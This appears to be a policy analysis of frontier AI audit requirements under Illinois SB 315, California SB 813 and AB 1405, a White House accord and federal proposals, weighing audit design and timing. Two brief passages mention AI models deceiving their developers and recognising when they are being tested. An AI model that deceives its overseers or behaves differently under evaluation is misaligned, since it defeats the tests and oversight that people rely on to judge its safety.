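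The act does not set a deadline for auditors to finish. A developer that hires an auditor in the autumn of 2028 may not receive the report until 2029. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any updates to the act by 1 January 2029 and every year after that, so it may have few audit reports to use for its first recommendations.

Illinois avoided one problem that New York City had with its hiring law. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements, and the agency will publish a list of those that have. Outsiders will therefore know roughly how many audits to expect and can ask why one is missing.

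### Following a plan that contains a bad test

Suppose a developer promises in its plan to give each new model 200 multiple-choice questions about biology, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 90 per cent. One model scores 70 per cent, and the auditor confirms that staff gave the test, recorded the score correctly and showed it to the responsible manager. But the model could still be dangerous if it can help someone correct mistakes in the laboratory, which these questions do not measure. The developer has followed its plan and the auditor's report is accurate, but neither fact shows that the model is safe.

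The auditor does not have to assess whether 90 per cent is the right threshold or whether the questions are good. Its recommendations concern how the developer can improve its compliance. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged when the governor signed it that a company can do everything in its plan and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He called the law a huge step forward but wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves.

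The fines may also encourage vague plans. A developer that promises to hire outside experts before every release breaks the law if it forgets once. It can avoid that risk by saying only that it "may" hire them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that several developers' plans already contain commitments too vague to audit.

The incident reports could provide evidence that a test had failed. If a model passed its developer's tests and then caused serious harm, the agency could compare the report with the test results. But the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly, generally requiring death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Years could pass without such an incident, and the agency would learn nothing about the tests from the reports. Near misses would be more frequent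 and more useful, but developers do not have to report them.

### California's rules for auditors

California's two new laws concern auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day in September 2026, and each law makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for a different part of the system.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, its criteria for choosing them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, measures and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency does not have to write a standard test. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in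 AI safety help identify suitable standards.

The agency must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no fixed interval. An earlier version of the bill required a review at least once a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the wording changed so that officials would not be constantly reviewing standards as the number of standards grew. The earlier version would also have created a commission to write standards and allowed it to test them in voluntary pilots. Legislators removed the commission and the clause on pilots before they passed the bill. The final law does not forbid pilots, but it does not assign anyone to run them.

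Under this arrangement, different verifiers could use different methods at the same time. The agency could check whether those methods give similar results by having two verifiers assess the same model independently, but the law does not require such comparisons. Verifiers must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising their methods, but they need not include their assessment results.

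SB 813 also gives developers less protection than its drafters first proposed. One early version would have let a developer use a model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to defend a weak method than European firms that follow a harmonised standard have.

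AB 1405 determines who may carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or perform audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions:

- Auditors may not have interests that would impair their independence, or audit their own work.
- They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
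- Nobody may seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards.
- The audit team must have the necessary knowledge, but the law does not require an examination.
- Auditors must follow widely recognised standards, as far as suitable ones are available.

Licensed accountants can meet some of these conditions by following their profession's rules. Accounting firms can therefore enter the market quickly, and they have experience checking whether a company followed its procedures. That experience is less useful for deciding whether a test of an AI model is valid.

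Two clauses could help expose faulty methods. Auditors must describe the basis for any claim that their procedures are accurate, reliable or valid, and the agency will publish these descriptions with trade secrets removed. A researcher could then look for auditors who base their claims of validity only on their own experience. Each audit report must also state what the auditor did not examine and where evidence was missing.

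Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so California will have rules for auditors before it has created any demand for their work. Illinois will create that demand a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no dates. They agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

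The accord's pledges are voluntary, and none of its deadlines is for finishing an audit or publishing the findings. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December, even if the auditor had produced nothing a year later.

| Date | Source | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Companies hire auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord | Companies have minimum internal standards for safety controls |
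| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits begin |
| 1 January 2028 | California SB 813 | The state publishes criteria for recognised verifiers |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois SB 315 | The agency recommends any changes to the act |
| 1 January 2029 | California AB 1405 | Auditors must be on the state register |

The companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls to be audited. This could work well if the auditors help improve the standards, but an auditor who helps a company write its standards may be reluctant to criticise them later. California's new law bans auditors from evaluating controls they helped design, but only from 2029 and only for audits connected with state law.

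These early audits may influence how audits are done in Illinois. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify who sets them. By 2028, the only established practices may be the ones these six companies and their auditors worked out in 2027. David traced the QWERTY keyboard's success to the teachers who first adapted touch typing to it, and the first auditors of frontier developers could similarly influence which practices become standard.

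### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires an audit. The verifier would check compliance and assess whether the developer's safety plan, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. In the earlier example, the verifier could object that multiple-choice questions about biology are a poor test of danger.

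The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, review their results and publish periodic summaries. It could also suspend a verifier. Only licensed verifiers could do audits, so the Center would have to set qualifications and approve some applicants before any audit could begin. In practice, the mandate would therefore depend on the supply of auditors.

The same month, Anthropic proposed its own timetable, under which developers would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the company's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. Six months is short, given that European standards bodies missed a deadline of almost two years. But the evaluator could write its review without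 waiting for an agreed standard, because it would explain its judgement instead of applying a pass mark.

If federal law eventually requires similar audits, the Illinois agency may accept compliance with it in place of the state's own requirements, provided the federal audits are at least roughly as strict. Companies would then avoid two overlapping audits, but any fault in the federal method would also affect oversight in Illinois.

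### The case for waiting

Opponents of the Illinois audit requirement argue that accepted standards and qualified auditors do not yet exist and that a state should not require audits until they do. Not all of them reject auditing itself.

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected mainly to the lack of standards. It wrote that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk a fine. It also objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, because nobody had defined "unreasonable." Legislators passed the act without that ban but did not add a standard for auditors.

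The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the required audit is modest. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan without an agreed measure of a model's danger. This is a good answer to the claim that the audit is impossible, but it means accepting much of what the critics say about measurement, since the audit is feasible largely because it does not assess whether the tests work.

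The technology trade group CTA told an Illinois senator that the market did not yet have enough qualified auditors. The field is almost certainly small, but few audits are required. If six developers each need ten auditors for three months a year, the whole state requirement takes 15 person-years of work annually, whereas the EU's notified bodies had thousands of medical devices to review. The Illinois law also gives developers almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audits. The harder problem is finding auditors who understand frontier models but have no financial interest in their developers.

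Some supporters of auditing also worry about writing weak methods into law. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed California's SB 813, warned that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. Illinois has largely avoided this problem by leaving methods to auditors. A weak method could still become entrenched through habit, especially if every auditor copies the same checklist to avoid criticism. The Illinois law includes no process for identifying or replacing such a method.

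The critics also proposed alternatives. CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include large technology companies, asked the governor to veto the bill and follow Virginia, which has ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible. Before requiring audits, it argued, Illinois should find out:

1. whether qualified and credible auditors exist;
2. what standards they would apply;
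3. how the state would ensure consistency and accountability;
4. whether the state needs to license or certify them.

A study can answer the first question by counting auditors and examining their qualifications, but it can reveal little about their consistency until at least two have examined the same company. CCIA is right that the state should have this information, but some of it can come only from audits, so a trial with volunteer companies would provide more of it than a study.

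CTA suggested waiting for results from California and New York. Those states will produce evidence about safety plans and incident reports, but not about audits, because their laws don't require frontier developers to undergo them. NetChoice wanted any audit duty to take effect only after a study had finished and the missing foundations were in place. This resembles the conditional start that the European Commission proposed for its rules for high-risk AI, but without a final date, so the duty might never begin if the industry was slow to develop standards.

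### The case for acting now

Supporters of the mandate expect auditing expertise to develop after the law takes effect, not before. The NYU Stern center expects the law to spur auditing expertise, standards and methods across the country. Firms have little reason to train specialists until developers are required to hire them.

Experience elsewhere supports this only in part. American accounting firms did take on the extra work that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, though at a high price. Europe's medical device rules also created demand, but years later there were still too few notified bodies. For frontier AI, the market could be too small to attract much investment. If there were only six audits, a firm that won two would depend heavily on those two clients, which would make it harder to give either one a bad report.

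Public money could reduce that dependence. Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't rely on one developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. A government assessor would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new release.

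A mandate should also produce data, as supporters hope, but what kind depends on what auditors have to examine. The Illinois reports will show whether developers keep their promises and how good their internal controls are, but not how often two evaluators disagree about a model's danger or how often a dangerous model passes a test.

The most urgent argument against delay is that it leaves serious risks without independent examination. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was not obvious which standards would work. It wrote that the way to find out was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". In June 2026, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a certain level of computing power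 for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

Amodei's stated reason is that risks once thought abstract are now "clearly here". That makes early coverage more valuable and, as in the worked example, could justify skipping a pilot. But urgency does not make the test valid, and some AI models now recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests harder to interpret than it was in 2024.

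The urgency argument also does not fit the Illinois law very well. If the danger is that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, an auditor who checks whether the developer followed its plan will catch a missed test but not a misleading one. Amodei's reasoning supports outside tests of the models themselves, but the critics' doubts about standards are strongest for those tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "audit" to mean both compliance checks and tests for dangerous capabilities. A state can require compliance audits now with little risk that they will prove impossible to carry out. It has less reason to trust a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, but it can require outside evaluators to run those tests and publish their reasoning before it lets the results decide whether a company may release a model.

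### Learning from a handful of developers

Because there are so few developers, phasing in audits company by company saves few audits and makes a fault in the audit method less likely to appear in the first year. Suppose six developers are covered, each has one audit a year, and a fault in the method is visible in 10 per cent of audits. If all six take part in the first year, the chance that the fault appears at least once is 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). Starting with three lowers the chance to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³) and saves only three audits.

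Phasing in the penalties would keep all six. In the first year, every developer would undergo the audit and publish the findings, but none would be fined for a deviation that it disclosed and corrected. Developers might then be more candid with their auditors. However, ways to game the audit could stay hidden, as in any stage without fines.

Illinois might be able to phase in enforcement without changing its law. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation. Before 2028, the attorney general could announce how the office would treat problems that companies reported themselves. The office should still penalise a developer that refused to be audited, because there would be no report to learn from.

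Audits can also become deeper in stages. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the findings than the last. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A law could follow the same progression, first requiring auditors to check documents and controls, then to repeat some of the developer's tests, and finally to design their own.

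If the deepest work came last for everyone, however, the government would learn little about the tests in the early years. A better plan would be to give all six developers the basic audit and choose two at random each year for a deep one. The government could then see what the basic audit had missed at those two companies. Finding even one dangerous model that had passed its tests at a developer with a clean basic audit would be informative.

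Regulators can also get more evidence by sampling test results instead of companies. Suppose each of the six developers releases four models a year and tests each model for Amodei's four dangers, producing 96 results. Outside evaluators then pick 19 of these at random and check each for the same danger with a test of their own design. If 10 per cent of the original results are wrong, the sample has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one wrong result (1 − 0.9¹⁹). The evaluators must still recognise the error, which will be harder if their test shares the original's faults.

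A second auditor would provide another source of evidence. Two auditors could independently judge how each of the six developers handled the ten subjects in its safety plan, giving 60 pairs of judgements. If the auditors disagreed in 10% of these pairs, the state would have six disagreements to investigate in the first year. Some would come from careless work and others from unclear rules, and these two problems would need different remedies.

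Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, ahead of the legal requirement, to find and fix problems. A private trial would help a company prepare, but regulators would learn from it only if the company shared the auditor's method and any disputed findings, which the Illinois act does not require for a trial.
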